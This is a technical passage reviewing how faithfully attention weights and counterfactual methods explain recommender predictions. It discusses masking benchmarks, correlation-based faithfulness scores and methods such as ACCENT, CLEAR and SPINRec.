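The reverse test keeps only the inputs that an explanation ranks highest. If the explanation is good, the model should make nearly the same prediction. *Attention Is Not the Only Choice* ran this test on a recommender that scores products using paths through a graph. The researchers kept only the paths with the most attention and measured the average squared difference between the new score and the original. For comparison, they did the same with an equal number of random paths.

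| Dataset | Most attended paths | Random paths |
|---|---|---|
| MovieLens | 0.045 | 0.492 |
| Amazon toys | 0.263 | 0.337 |
| Amazon musical instruments | 0.661 | 0.998 |
| Amazon car products | 0.656 | 0.630 |

On MovieLens, the attention weights identified most of what the model's predictions depended on, but on car products they did no better than chance. The same design can therefore have informative weights on one dataset and uninformative ones on another, which is a reason to run such tests on the data a service uses. The averages cover only "several" user-item pairs, so the small differences may be noise.

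*Fidelity-Aware Recommendation Explanations via Stochastic Path Integration* (2025) tests explanations both by removing the highest-ranked parts of a user's history and by keeping only those parts. It records the change in the recommended item's rank or in the model's confidence. In its example, masking the items that an explanation gives for *The Lion King* makes the film drop far enough down the list that a user would notice.

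### Inputs unlike the training data

All these tests give the model altered inputs, and it may respond to the alteration itself as well as to the missing information. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) gives the example of a model that has learned to judge the sentiment of single words. If a researcher replaces a word with a blank symbol that never appeared in training, the model's output is largely an arbitrary result of its design and random starting values. Every importance score would then compare the output for a real word with that arbitrary output.

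Hase and colleagues point out that the replacement still caused the change in this particular model's output, but they object that people expect an importance score to reflect what the model learned from data. They propose training the model on complete inputs together with copies that have most of the words removed at random, so that inputs with missing words are no longer unusual. Across six text datasets, this lowered accuracy by only 0.7 points on average.

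Masking can also distort comparisons between explanations. Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024), in *F-Fidelity*, found that simply removing inputs sometimes scores random explanations higher than explanations known to be correct. An older remedy, remove and retrain, deletes the inputs that an explanation ranks highest and trains a new model on what remains. But the pattern of deleted inputs can reveal the right answer to the new model, and each explanation method needs its own retrained model. Zheng and colleagues instead fine-tune one model on randomly masked inputs and never remove more during the test than they did in training. They tested this method by adding increasing amounts of random error to a good explanation, which gave them a known ranking from best to worst. Their scores recovered that ranking better than those of earlier methods.

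Deleting part of the input is less likely to produce an input unlike the training data in recommenders than in image or text models, if the remaining items are shifted to close the gap. A history of 49 films is as normal as one of 50, but a sentence missing its verb is ungrammatical. However, closing the gap changes the positions of other films, and models such as SASRec use position. Replacing an item with a blank vector keeps the positions but creates an input that does not occur in ordinary SASRec training.

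### A benchmark with two models

In 2026, Pandey and colleagues at the bank Capital One published what they describe as the first systematic benchmark of methods for explaining trained sequential recommenders. It covers ten explanation methods and several types of model. Masked histories would be unlike the training data of a model trained only on complete ones, so they train two models with the same architecture. They train Model A on complete histories, and the explanation methods score the items in its histories. They train Model B, the probe, on histories in which each item has a 5 per cent chance of being replaced by a vector of zeros.

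For each test history, they sort the items by their scores from model A and divide them into 20 groups, each with 5 per cent of the items. With 200 films, the first group holds the ten highest-scoring films and the last group the ten lowest. They mask one group at a time, leave the other 19 in place, and record the probability that model B gives to the target, such as the next film. Averaging over all test histories gives one probability $y_g$ for each group $g$. The faithfulness score is the ordinary (Pearson) correlation

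$$c_f = \mathrm{corr}(\bar\phi_g,\, y_g), \qquad g = 1, \dots, 20,$$

where $\bar\phi_g$ is the group's average importance score. The best value is −1, because masking the more important groups should leave lower probabilities. A positive value means that masking the supposedly important items left higher probabilities than masking the unimportant ones.

The benchmark uses two datasets. For MovieLens, the task is the usual one of predicting the next film, using histories of 200 films. KuaiRand records how people watch short videos, and the task is to predict whether a user will watch the latest one for at least 18 seconds. Pandey and colleagues used 100 KuaiRand users, with histories of 100 and 1,000 videos.

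The attention scores come from attention tracing, a version of rollout. Grad-SAM, a form of gradient-weighted attention, multiplies each attention weight by the gradient of the output with respect to that weight, to account for the item's effect on the target. Integrated Gradients adds up gradients as the input changes in small steps from zeros to the real history. The table shows $c_f$ for each method. The "plain" Transformer lacks the design features specific to SASRec and BERT4Rec.

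| Importance score | Model | KuaiRand, 100 videos | KuaiRand, 1,000 videos | MovieLens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | | −0.071 | +0.064 | −0.012 |
| Attention tracing | Plain Transformer | +0.930 | +0.178 | −0.951 |
| Attention tracing | SASRec | +0.375 | +0.142 | −0.032 |
| Attention tracing | BERT4Rec | −0.746 | −0.529 | −0.944 |
| Gradient-weighted attention | Plain Transformer | −0.825 | −0.308 | −0.986 |
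| Gradient-weighted attention | SASRec | −0.948 | −0.983 | −0.904 |
| Gradient-weighted attention | BERT4Rec | −0.881 | −0.923 | −0.961 |
| Integrated Gradients | Convolutional network | −0.972 | −0.908 | −0.952 |

For the plain Transformer, attention tracing was almost perfectly wrong on KuaiRand and almost perfectly right on MovieLens. One possible reason for the +0.930 on KuaiRand is that attention went to videos that counted against the target, like *E.T.* in the *Goldfinger* example. Attention has no sign, so such videos would count as failures in the test even if they were influential. Nobody could have told from the weights alone whether the tracing was right or wrong.

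Weighting by the gradient improved the score in all nine comparisons. This is the benchmark's clearest result, because each comparison holds the architecture and dataset fixed. The comparison with Integrated Gradients is harder to interpret because Pandey and colleagues ran that method only on a convolutional network, which has no attention, and the attention methods only on Transformers, so the difference in scores reflects both the method and the model. They conclude that gradient-based methods are the most faithful and name GradientSHAP, a relative of Integrated Gradients, as one of the two best. On MovieLens, however, attention tracing scored better than GradientSHAP (−0.792) in two of the three Transformers.

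### Long histories

According to the abstract, gradient-weighted attention becomes less faithful on long histories because softmax weights become more equal. The evidence comes from the plain Transformer on KuaiRand, where $c_f$ was −0.83 with 100 videos, −0.95 with 300, −0.37 with 500, −0.67 with 750 and −0.31 with 1,000. Faithfulness did decline, but unevenly, and the best score was at 300 videos.

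SASRec and BERT4Rec show no such decline, although they also use softmax attention. Both scored slightly better with 1,000 videos than with 100. Drift towards equal weights therefore can't be the whole explanation, unless it affects the plain Transformer much more. Measuring the entropy of the weights at each length would show whether it does. Unlike the other two models, the plain Transformer uses the same parameters for both layers, which may also have contributed.

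The KuaiRand figures for SASRec and BERT4Rec are in some doubt because the appendix says the researchers trained both models only on MovieLens. Yet the paper reports faithfulness scores, parameter counts and prediction accuracy for both on KuaiRand, so the appendix sentence may be left over from an earlier draft. The MovieLens figures are unaffected.

### What the correlation leaves out

The score $c_f$ doesn't measure how much masking changes the prediction, so both the −0.95 and the plain Transformer's +0.930 could reflect a large effect or a negligible one. Suppose the importance scores fall evenly from group to group, and masking the top group leaves a probability of 0.20, the next 0.22, and so on up to 0.58 for the last. Then $c_f$ is −1. It is also −1 if the probabilities run from 0.5000 to 0.5019 in equal steps, a difference no user would notice. Reporting the drop in probability or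 rank alongside $c_f$ would show the size of the effect.

The correlation is also computed from only 20 points. Across sets of 20 unrelated pairs of numbers, the correlation varies around zero with a standard deviation of about 0.23, so chance could easily explain SASRec's −0.032 but not values near −0.9.

Averaging over histories before calculating the correlation makes weak relationships look strong. Suppose the correlation between score and effect is $r$ within each history, the rest is independent noise, and the researchers average over $N$ histories. The correlation between the averages is then about

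$$\frac{r}{\sqrt{r^2 + (1-r^2)/N}}.$$

With $r = -0.1$ and $N = 1{,}000$, this is −0.95. The ranking would be close to useless for any one user but look almost perfect in the benchmark. The MovieLens test set has 51,549 histories, though many come from the same users and aren't independent. A high $c_f$ therefore supports a claim about the average history, but does not by itself support an explanation such as "because you watched X", which is about one person's history.

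Another problem is that masking tests how the second model, B, uses the history, while the explanation describes model A. If the two models rely on different films, a faithful account of A would score badly. Hase and colleagues make this criticism of an earlier method that used a separate evaluation model. The concern is realistic, since Jain and Madhyastha found that two training runs of the same recommender shared only about two thirds of their most attended items. Computing the importance scores from model B as well, and then masking items in that same model, would be a simple check that needs no further training.

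Training model B with random masks also leaves some test inputs unlike its training data. In training, about ten of the 200 films in a history are missing, scattered throughout it. If an explanation method ranks the ten latest films highest, the test removes all of them at once, which random masking would do in about one in ten trillion histories. Zheng and colleagues reduce this problem by removing only a random part of the highest-ranked inputs each time.

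### Why the 2021 and 2026 results differ

In Baumhauer's thesis, rollout and gradients ranked the items in MovieLens histories almost identically, with a correlation of 0.98 for two-layer SASRec. In the 2026 benchmark, attention tracing did no better than random scores for a two-layer SASRec trained on the same MovieLens ratings.

The two results don't strictly contradict each other, because one compares attention with gradient length, which contains the attention weight as a factor, and the other compares it with the effect of removing items. The benchmark didn't test gradient length on SASRec, and it might do badly there. If so, rollout would have agreed closely with a poor measure.

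That can't be the full explanation, because rollout also beat random order in the thesis's deletion test. Some of the difference may come from how the tests treat the direction of a change. Baumhauer counted any change in the predictions, while Pandey and colleagues averaged the target's probability, so increases and decreases cancel out. Highly attended films could strongly affect SASRec's recommendations but raise the target's probability only about as often as they lower it. Rollout would then pass Baumhauer's test, and attention tracing would fail Pandey and colleagues' test. Gradient-weighted attention takes the target into account, which would fit its much better score of −0.904.

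Sequence length and the number of heads are less likely causes. The thesis used sequences of 50 films and one or two heads, while the benchmark used sequences of 200 films and four heads. But the plain Transformer and BERT4Rec had the same settings as SASRec in the benchmark, and attention tracing scored about −0.95 for both. Length or heads could explain SASRec's result only in combination with something specific to SASRec.

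One such feature is how attention tracing treats skip connections. Pandey and colleagues took the method from *Structured Self-Attention Weights Encode Semantics in Sentiment Analysis* (Wu, Nguyen and Ong, 2020), which examined whether attention falls on emotional words. Wu and colleagues deliberately left out the skip connections, which Baumhauer's rollout includes. In the earlier example, with *Alien*, *Gravity* and *Paddington* watched in that order, this difference reverses the position of the latest film.

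| | *Alien* | *Gravity* | *Paddington* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollout, with skip connections | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.42 |
| Tracing, without skip connections | 0.74 | 0.18 | 0.08 |

The effect grows with the length of the history, because SASRec lets each position attend only to itself and earlier ones. If a two-layer model spread its attention evenly over 200 films, tracing would give the first film nearly 1,200 times the score of the latest, while rollout would give the latest about 25 times the score of the first. Trained weights on MovieLens are higher for recent films, so the real gap should be smaller. BERT4Rec has no such restriction on attention, and the description of the plain Transformer doesn't mention one, which would explain why SASRec is the exception.

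Misplacing only the latest film could bring $c_f$ close to zero. Suppose masking the group with the latest film lowers the target's probability from 0.5 to 0.3, and masking any other group changes nothing. If the importance scores fall evenly from group to group and the latest film is in the tenth of the 20 groups, $c_f$ is −0.02. The same mistake would barely change a rank correlation within each history. If two rankings of 200 films differ only in that one puts the latest film first and the other puts it last, their Spearman correlation is still 0.97.

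Grouping histories probably doesn't explain the near-zero score by itself, since averaging tends to strengthen a weak but consistent relationship. It could produce such a score only if the relationship ran in different directions for different users, or if the attention weights didn't reflect something that matters for nearly all of them, such as the latest film.

The easiest way to test the skip-connection explanation is to recalculate $c_f$ for the existing SASRec model with rollout in place of tracing, which requires no retraining. If the score moves from −0.03 to near −0.9, the formula caused the original result. Adding plain gradient length to the same test would show whether the measure that rollout agreed with in the thesis is a good one.

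If neither resolves the conflict, a larger experiment could separate the remaining causes. Researchers would train SASRec on MovieLens with random masking, use that same model for both the explanations and the masking tests, and repeat this with several random seeds. They would vary the history length (50 or 200 films) and the number of heads (one or four) independently. For every history, they would mask one film at a time and record how much the target's probability, its rank and the whole list change. They could then calculate the correlation within each history and across grouped averages from the same data, and compare every method with a ranking that puts the latest film first.

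## Counterfactual explanations compared with attention

Masking tests score a whole ranking of a user's history. A counterfactual explanation makes a narrower claim, which is that removing a few particular items would change the recommendation. *Mitigating Popularity Bias in Counterfactual Explanations using Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of a user who gets *John Wick* because of *Taken* and *The Equalizer*, and who would otherwise have got *Mean Girls*. For a history $H$, a recommended item $r$ and a replacement $r^*$, the task is to find the smallest set $E$ that reverses their order:

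$$\min_{E \subseteq H} |E| \quad \text{subject to} \quad S_{r^*}(H \setminus E) > S_r(H \setminus E),$$

where $S$ is the model's score.

Such an explanation is easy to check by removing the items and running the model again, but it is harder to find. A history of 50 films has 20,875 subsets of one to three films, too many to try for every recommendation, so a search needs a good order in which to try them. Attention weights provide an order without extra computation. If they reflect what drives the prediction, searching in that order should find sets about as small as those from a method designed to find counterfactual explanations.

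### Searching in order of attention

The simplest search removes the most attended item, then the next, and stops when the recommendation changes. In the earlier example, films A, B and C matched a candidate with strengths 3, 1 and −1, and one model gave them weights of 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1, for a score of 1.2. Suppose the runner-up matches every film with strength 1, so it always scores 1.0. The search removes B first, which raises the candidate's score to 1.67. It then removes A too, which lowers the score to −1, and the runner-up is recommended instead. The search returns A and B, although removing A alone would have changed the recommendation by lowering the candidate's score to 0.75.

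The search avoids this mistake if it adds an item to the set only when removing that item narrows the gap between the top two candidates. This check gives the sign of each item's effect, which attention weights lack, so the search skips B and returns A.

### ACCENT

Tran, Ghazimatin and Saha Roy (2021), in *Counterfactual Explanations for Neural Recommenders*, compared both versions of this search with their own method, ACCENT. ACCENT estimates what the model would have recommended if it had never seen certain films in its training data. Retraining for every possible set would take too long, so ACCENT uses influence functions, which approximate how the model's parameters $\theta$ would shift without a training example $z$:

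$$\theta^{-z} - \theta \approx \frac{1}{n}\, Q^{-1}\, \nabla L(z, \theta).$$

Here $n$ is the number of training examples, $L$ is the loss and $Q$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss. The shifted parameters give new scores for the recommended film and for a possible replacement. ACCENT sorts the user's films by how much each one narrows the gap between those two scores, and adds films to the set until their estimated combined effect closes the gap. It does this for every replacement in the original top 5, 10 or 20 and keeps the smallest set.

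Tran and colleagues tested two recommenders, NCF and RCF, on 452 MovieLens users. They ran the attention searches only on RCF, which applies attention to a user's past films and their relations to the candidate, because NCF has no attention. For each explanation, they deleted its films from the training data, retrained the model and checked whether the expected replacement came first. The table shows the RCF results with replacements from the top five.

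| How the search ranks films | Replacement confirmed | Average set size |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 73.0% | 9.36 |
| Attention, with the gap check | 77.0% | 3.55 |
| Influence on the top film's score | 80.8% | 4.85 |
| Influence on the top film's score, with the gap check | 81.6% | 4.15 |
| ACCENT | 81.9% | 2.83 |

The figures reported by Tran and colleagues support a weaker claim than their conclusion that attention is not explanation. Retraining confirmed 370 of ACCENT's explanations and 348 of those from attention with the gap check, a difference of 22 users. Adding the check alone removed almost nine tenths of the difference in set size between raw attention and ACCENT. With the check, attention even produced smaller sets than the influence scores did, though retraining confirmed fewer of them.

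The retraining also puts attention at a disadvantage. Attention weights describe how a trained model combines the films in a history, while influence functions estimate how the model would differ if it had been trained without them. The attention searches rely on the assumption that the parameters stay fixed, and some of their failures may come from that assumption rather than from a poor ranking. A test that removed films only from the input would distinguish between these two causes.

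ACCENT also has the advantage of comparing two films directly. RCF computes its attention for each candidate, so a search could rank the items in the history by the difference between their weights for the top film and for the replacement. Tran and colleagues didn't try this.

Although ACCENT was designed to produce counterfactual explanations, retraining confirmed only 57 per cent of its explanations on NCF. Its estimates of the influence of sets of films were off by about as much as the true influence varied from case to case.

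### From attention to a causal graph

In *CLEAR*, Nisimov, Rohekar and colleagues (2022) start from attention weights but use them differently. They argue that a large weight shows only that two items are associated, and that the association may be due to a third item or to something unobserved, such as what the user was looking for that day. Their method has five steps.

1. BERT4Rec recommends a film for a user's history.
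2. CLEAR adds that film to the history, runs the model again and takes the table of attention weights $A$ from the last layer.
3. It computes $K = AA^\top$ and a correlation $\rho_{ij} = K_{ij}/\sqrt{K_{ii}K_{jj}}$ for each pair of items.
4. It links two items in a graph unless their correlation disappears once it takes other items into account.
5. It removes sets of items close to the recommendation in this graph, starting with single items, and stops when BERT4Rec recommends something else.

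The correlation in step 3 is the cosine between two rows of the attention table. It is high when two items attend to the same things, even if they pay little attention to each other. Step 4 relies on partial correlation, which for a single third item $k$ is

$$\rho_{ij\cdot k} = \frac{\rho_{ij} - \rho_{ik}\,\rho_{jk}}{\sqrt{(1-\rho_{ik}^2)(1-\rho_{jk}^2)}}.$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the recommended film is *Interstellar*. It has a correlation of 0.48 with *Alien* and 0.8 with *Gravity*, and *Alien* and *Gravity* have a correlation of 0.6. Since 0.6 × 0.8 is 0.48, the partial correlation between *Alien* and *Interstellar*, controlling for *Gravity*, is zero, so CLEAR drops the link between them. It would try removing *Gravity* first.

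The graph shortens the search by ruling out some sets. In an example from the paper, the history has four films, and CLEAR tries at most five of the 15 possible sets. It never tries the first film alone. Its answer is the smallest set the graph allows, so a smaller one may exist.

Nisimov and colleagues compared CLEAR with a search guided by raw attention weights, using BERT4Rec and the MovieLens-1M ratings. The raw-attention search ran BERT4Rec about three times as often per history as CLEAR did. CLEAR's sets were smaller in about half of the histories, larger in 8 per cent, and the same size in the remaining two fifths or so. CLEAR's replacements also tended to rank higher in the original top five. The paper reports the actual set sizes and replacement ranks only in graphs.

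In a follow-up, *Causal Interpretation of Self-Attention in Pre-Trained Transformers*, Rohekar, Gurwicz and Nisimov (2023) found a smaller advantage with the same recommender and dataset. The method, now called CLEANN, produced smaller sets than raw attention in about 25 per cent of histories and larger ones in 10 per cent. They also tested it on film reviews, where it searches for the fewest words whose removal changes a BERT model's prediction. The table shows average set sizes, with 25,000 reviews for each length.

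| Words or word pieces in the review | Attention | Attention, with the gap check | CLEANN |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5.5 | 3.6 | 2.8 |
| 30 | 8.9 | 4.6 | 3.5 |
| 40 | 12.7 | 6.0 | 3.6 |
| 60 | 13.1 | 6.4 | 3.5 |

Here the gap check removes 70 to 79 per cent of the difference in explanation length between raw attention and CLEANN. Together with the ACCENT results, this suggests that raw attention produces long explanations mainly because it includes items that don't support the prediction. The remaining difference is large for long reviews, where CLEANN needs little more than half as many words as attention with the gap check.

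### What CLEAR's success says about attention

CLEAR gets all its information about a history from attention weights, so BERT4Rec's attention must contain something useful even where the raw weights rank items poorly. This is weaker evidence for ordinary heat maps, which usually show one row of the attention table, because CLEAR uses the whole table, including the weights between past films. CLEAR also adds the recommended film before it reads the weights. BERT4Rec's attention doesn't normally depend on the candidate film, but the weights CLEAR uses can. If the raw-attention search used the usual weights, some of CLEAR's advantage may come from adding the film and not from the graph.

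The results also don't show that the graph is causally correct. CLEAR checks every set by running the recommender, so any set it returns changes the recommendation even if the graph is wrong. A wrong graph would make the search slower or the set larger. Nisimov and colleagues are careful to describe the graph as a projection of the model.

Rohekar and colleagues (2023) go further and argue that self-attention estimates a causal model of the input. They treat the layer's output as $Z = AV$, whose covariance is $A\,C_V A^\top$, where $C_V$ is the covariance of the value vectors. This equals $AA^\top$ only if $C_V$ is the identity matrix, which requires the value vectors of different items to be uncorrelated. They appeal to the central limit theorem for this, but that theorem describes the distribution of sums and doesn't imply that the vectors of related items, such as two *Star Trek* films,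 are uncorrelated.

A permutation test could measure how much the attention weights contribute. Researchers would shuffle the weights before building the graph, run the same search, and count the model runs and the items removed. If the sets of removed items were almost as small as with the original weights, their small size would be mostly due to the repeated runs of BERT4Rec. A search that ranks the films by their leave-one-out scores would be another useful comparison.

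The rank of the replacement is a less convincing measure than set size. Nisimov and colleagues want the removal to demote only the top recommendation, so that the original second choice replaces it. But suppose one James Bond film in the user's history led to the top two recommendations, both Bond films. Removing it would demote both, so the replacement would come from further down the list and a correct explanation would score badly.

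### General and specific paths

*Attention Is Not the Only Choice* applies counterfactual reasoning to paths through a graph rather than looking for the smallest set of history items. One of its two methods learns a small change to each path's vector that lowers the recommendation score as much as possible, and uses the drop in score as the path's weight. The other trains an agent to lower the score by replacing a few nodes on the paths with similar ones.

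The researchers argue that attention favours general paths, which do little to explain why a particular person would want a product. For one customer, the counterfactual weights of three paths were 0.190, 0.189 and 0.052. The third path runs through "Musical Instrument", the broadest category in a dataset of musical instruments. Attention gave the same paths weights of 0.028, 0.051 and 0.051, so the general path tied for the highest weight. A second example, with paths from the other method, showed a similar pattern, but two examples don't establish a tendency. The preference for specific paths is also partly a matter of plausibility. If the recommender relied on the broad category, a faithful explanation would have to include it.

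The stability results cover more paths, 100 in all. Over ten independent runs, the attention weights varied little for only 16 of them, while the counterfactual weights varied little for all 100. The instability of attention weights is a serious problem for anyone who shows them to customers, but stability alone isn't evidence of faithfulness, since equal weights for every path would be perfectly stable. The study also measured confidence by the entropy of the weights, which was 2.25 for attention and 1.87 for the counterfactual method. Lower entropy means that the weights single out fewer paths, but it isn't evidence of faithfulness either, because those paths could be the wrong ones.

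The test that keeps only the highest-ranked paths is more relevant. On car products, the average squared error in reproducing the original score was 0.656 for attention and 0.001 for both counterfactual methods. On musical instruments, it was 0.661 for attention and 0.333 and 0.261 for the counterfactual methods. However, the method with an error of 0.261 kept 37 paths on average, while attention was limited to 30.

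However, one result in the same comparison favors attention. TMER, an older recommender that also selects paths by attention, had an error of 0.044 on toys using only four paths, while the method that changes path vectors had an error of 0.056 using about ten. Attention weights from one model can evidently be much more useful than those from another.

Attention and counterfactual explanations perform about equally well on a different measure. *From Intrinsic to Counterfactual* compared the words that each kind of explanation picked out with the product features that users mentioned in their reviews. Attention had the higher F1 score on three of five datasets, and the counterfactual method had the higher score on the other two. This measures plausibility rather than faithfulness to the model, because users may care about features that the model ignores.

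### SPINRec and measures of fidelity

More recent work has largely stopped using attention as a baseline. *Fidelity-Aware Recommendation Explanations via Stochastic Path Integration* introduced SPINRec, an extension of Integrated Gradients, in November 2025. When Integrated Gradients starts from an empty history, items the user has never chosen stay at zero throughout and contribute nothing, although a recommender may also learn from what people haven't chosen. SPINRec instead starts from the histories of randomly sampled users, computes one explanation from each, and keeps the explanation with the best fidelity score. The benefit levels off at about ten starting points.

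The study uses four measures of fidelity:

- POS records whether the recommended item stays in the top 5, 10 or 20 after the removal of the highest-ranked history items. Lower is better.
- DEL is the share of the model's original confidence that remains after the removal. Lower is better.
- INS is the confidence when only the highest-ranked items remain, as a share of the original. Higher is better.
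- CDCG is $1/\log_2(1 + \text{rank})$ after the removal, so it falls as the recommendation drops down the list. Lower is better.

Each has two versions. One removes or adds items step by step through the whole history and averages the results. The other stops after a fixed number of items, such as two or four, which is closer to what a user would see. Baklanov, Bogina and colleagues proposed fixed lengths in *Refining Fidelity Metrics for Explainable Recommendations* because averages over a whole history don't reward short explanations. They also criticise older measures for mixing items that support a recommendation with items that count against it, as attention also does.

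The table shows the step-by-step version of POS for the top five on MovieLens. MF (matrix factorisation) represents users and films by vectors and multiplies them. VAE (variational autoencoder) compresses a user's history and reconstructs it.

| Explanation method | MF | VAE | NCF |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPINRec | 0.410 | 0.189 | 0.185 |
| Integrated Gradients from an empty history | 0.418 | 0.236 | 0.211 |
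| Influence on the recommended film's score | 0.432 | 0.234 | 0.215 |
| Similarity to the recommended film | 0.646 | 0.412 | 0.263 |
| ACCENT | 0.707 | 0.483 | 0.306 |

SPINRec did best on all three models, but it has an advantage because it picks the best of several explanations by a fidelity score, and the study also uses fidelity scores to evaluate it. Letting the other methods choose among ten attempts would show how much this matters.

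ACCENT came last in this table, behind a ranking of the history by similarity to the recommended film. Plain influence scores also beat it here, though it had beaten them in 2021. The two tests measure different things. ACCENT ranks highly the films that favour the top recommendation over one particular rival, so a film that supports both gets a low rank. Removing such a film can still push the recommendation out of the top five without helping the rival. A method's place in a comparison therefore depends heavily on which counterfactual question the test uses, and attention's poor result in 2021 may depend on it too.

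Even good short explanations rarely account for a recommendation. On MovieLens, removing the two films ranked highest in SPINRec's explanation pushed the recommendation out of the top five in 2.5 per cent of cases for MF, 10 per cent for VAE and 14 per cent for NCF. On Yahoo music data, the figures were between 26 and 31 per cent.

None of these three models uses attention over a user's history, so the study can't show whether attention weights would have found the same items. Running its measures on SASRec or NAIS, with attention among the methods compared, would test this.

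### An independent comparison

Tran and colleagues, Nisimov and colleagues, and the path and SPINRec teams all tested methods they had designed themselves. In *From Top-1 to Top-K*, Nguyen, Pham and colleagues (2026) re-tested eleven counterfactual methods on six recommenders under the same rules. The methods included ACCENT and LXR, which trains a separate network to score history items. The CLEAR on their list is an unrelated graph method with the same name.

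No method was best on every measure. With matrix factorisation on MovieLens, LXR pushed the recommended film out of the top three in 81 per cent of cases, but it removed 11 films on average. ACCENT removed one film on average and succeeded in 18 per cent of cases. A method can often raise its success rate by removing more films, so success rates mean little without set sizes. ACCENT's 18 per cent is also far below the 82 per cent it achieved on RCF in 2021, when the top film only had to lose first place.

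The benchmark confirmed LXR's original results for ranking history items, so researchers' tests of their own methods aren't always misleading. But it had no attention baseline, so the direct comparisons of attention with counterfactual methods still come from researchers proposing an alternative to attention.

### Several sets can be right

Even when a search finds the smallest set of items whose removal changes a recommendation, that set does not fully explain the recommendation. Hu (2025), in *A Reinforcement Learning Method to Factual and Counterfactual Explanations for Session-based Recommendation*, distinguishes these items from those that are enough to produce the recommendation by themselves. In Hu's illustration, removing two items changes the recommendation, while those two and a third are enough to produce it.

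There may also be several smallest sets of items whose removal changes the recommendation. Suppose a film is recommended only to people who have watched both *Alien* and *Gravity*. Removing either one changes the recommendation, so "because you watched *Alien*" and "because you watched *Gravity*" are both valid counterfactual explanations. A search returns whichever it tries first. If attention gave more weight to the other film, that would be counted as an error. A fairer test would accept any of the smallest sets. Wiegreffe and Pinter made a similar point about text models, arguing that one explanation of an output doesn't rule out another.

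When items are redundant, as with the two *Paddington* films, the smallest set whose removal changes the recommendation contains both. Attention might put nearly all its weight on one of them. That film would be a reasonable choice for a "because you watched" line but an incomplete counterfactual explanation.

Some newer systems turn these sets into prose. *From Counterfactual Edits to Human Narratives* (2026) gives a language model the items whose removal changes the recommendation, along with a sample of the user's other items, and asks it to write an explanation. The model might write that *Taken* and *The Equalizer* led to the recommendation of *John Wick* because the user likes stories about revenge. Removing the two films can confirm that the recommendation depends on them, but not that revenge is the reason.
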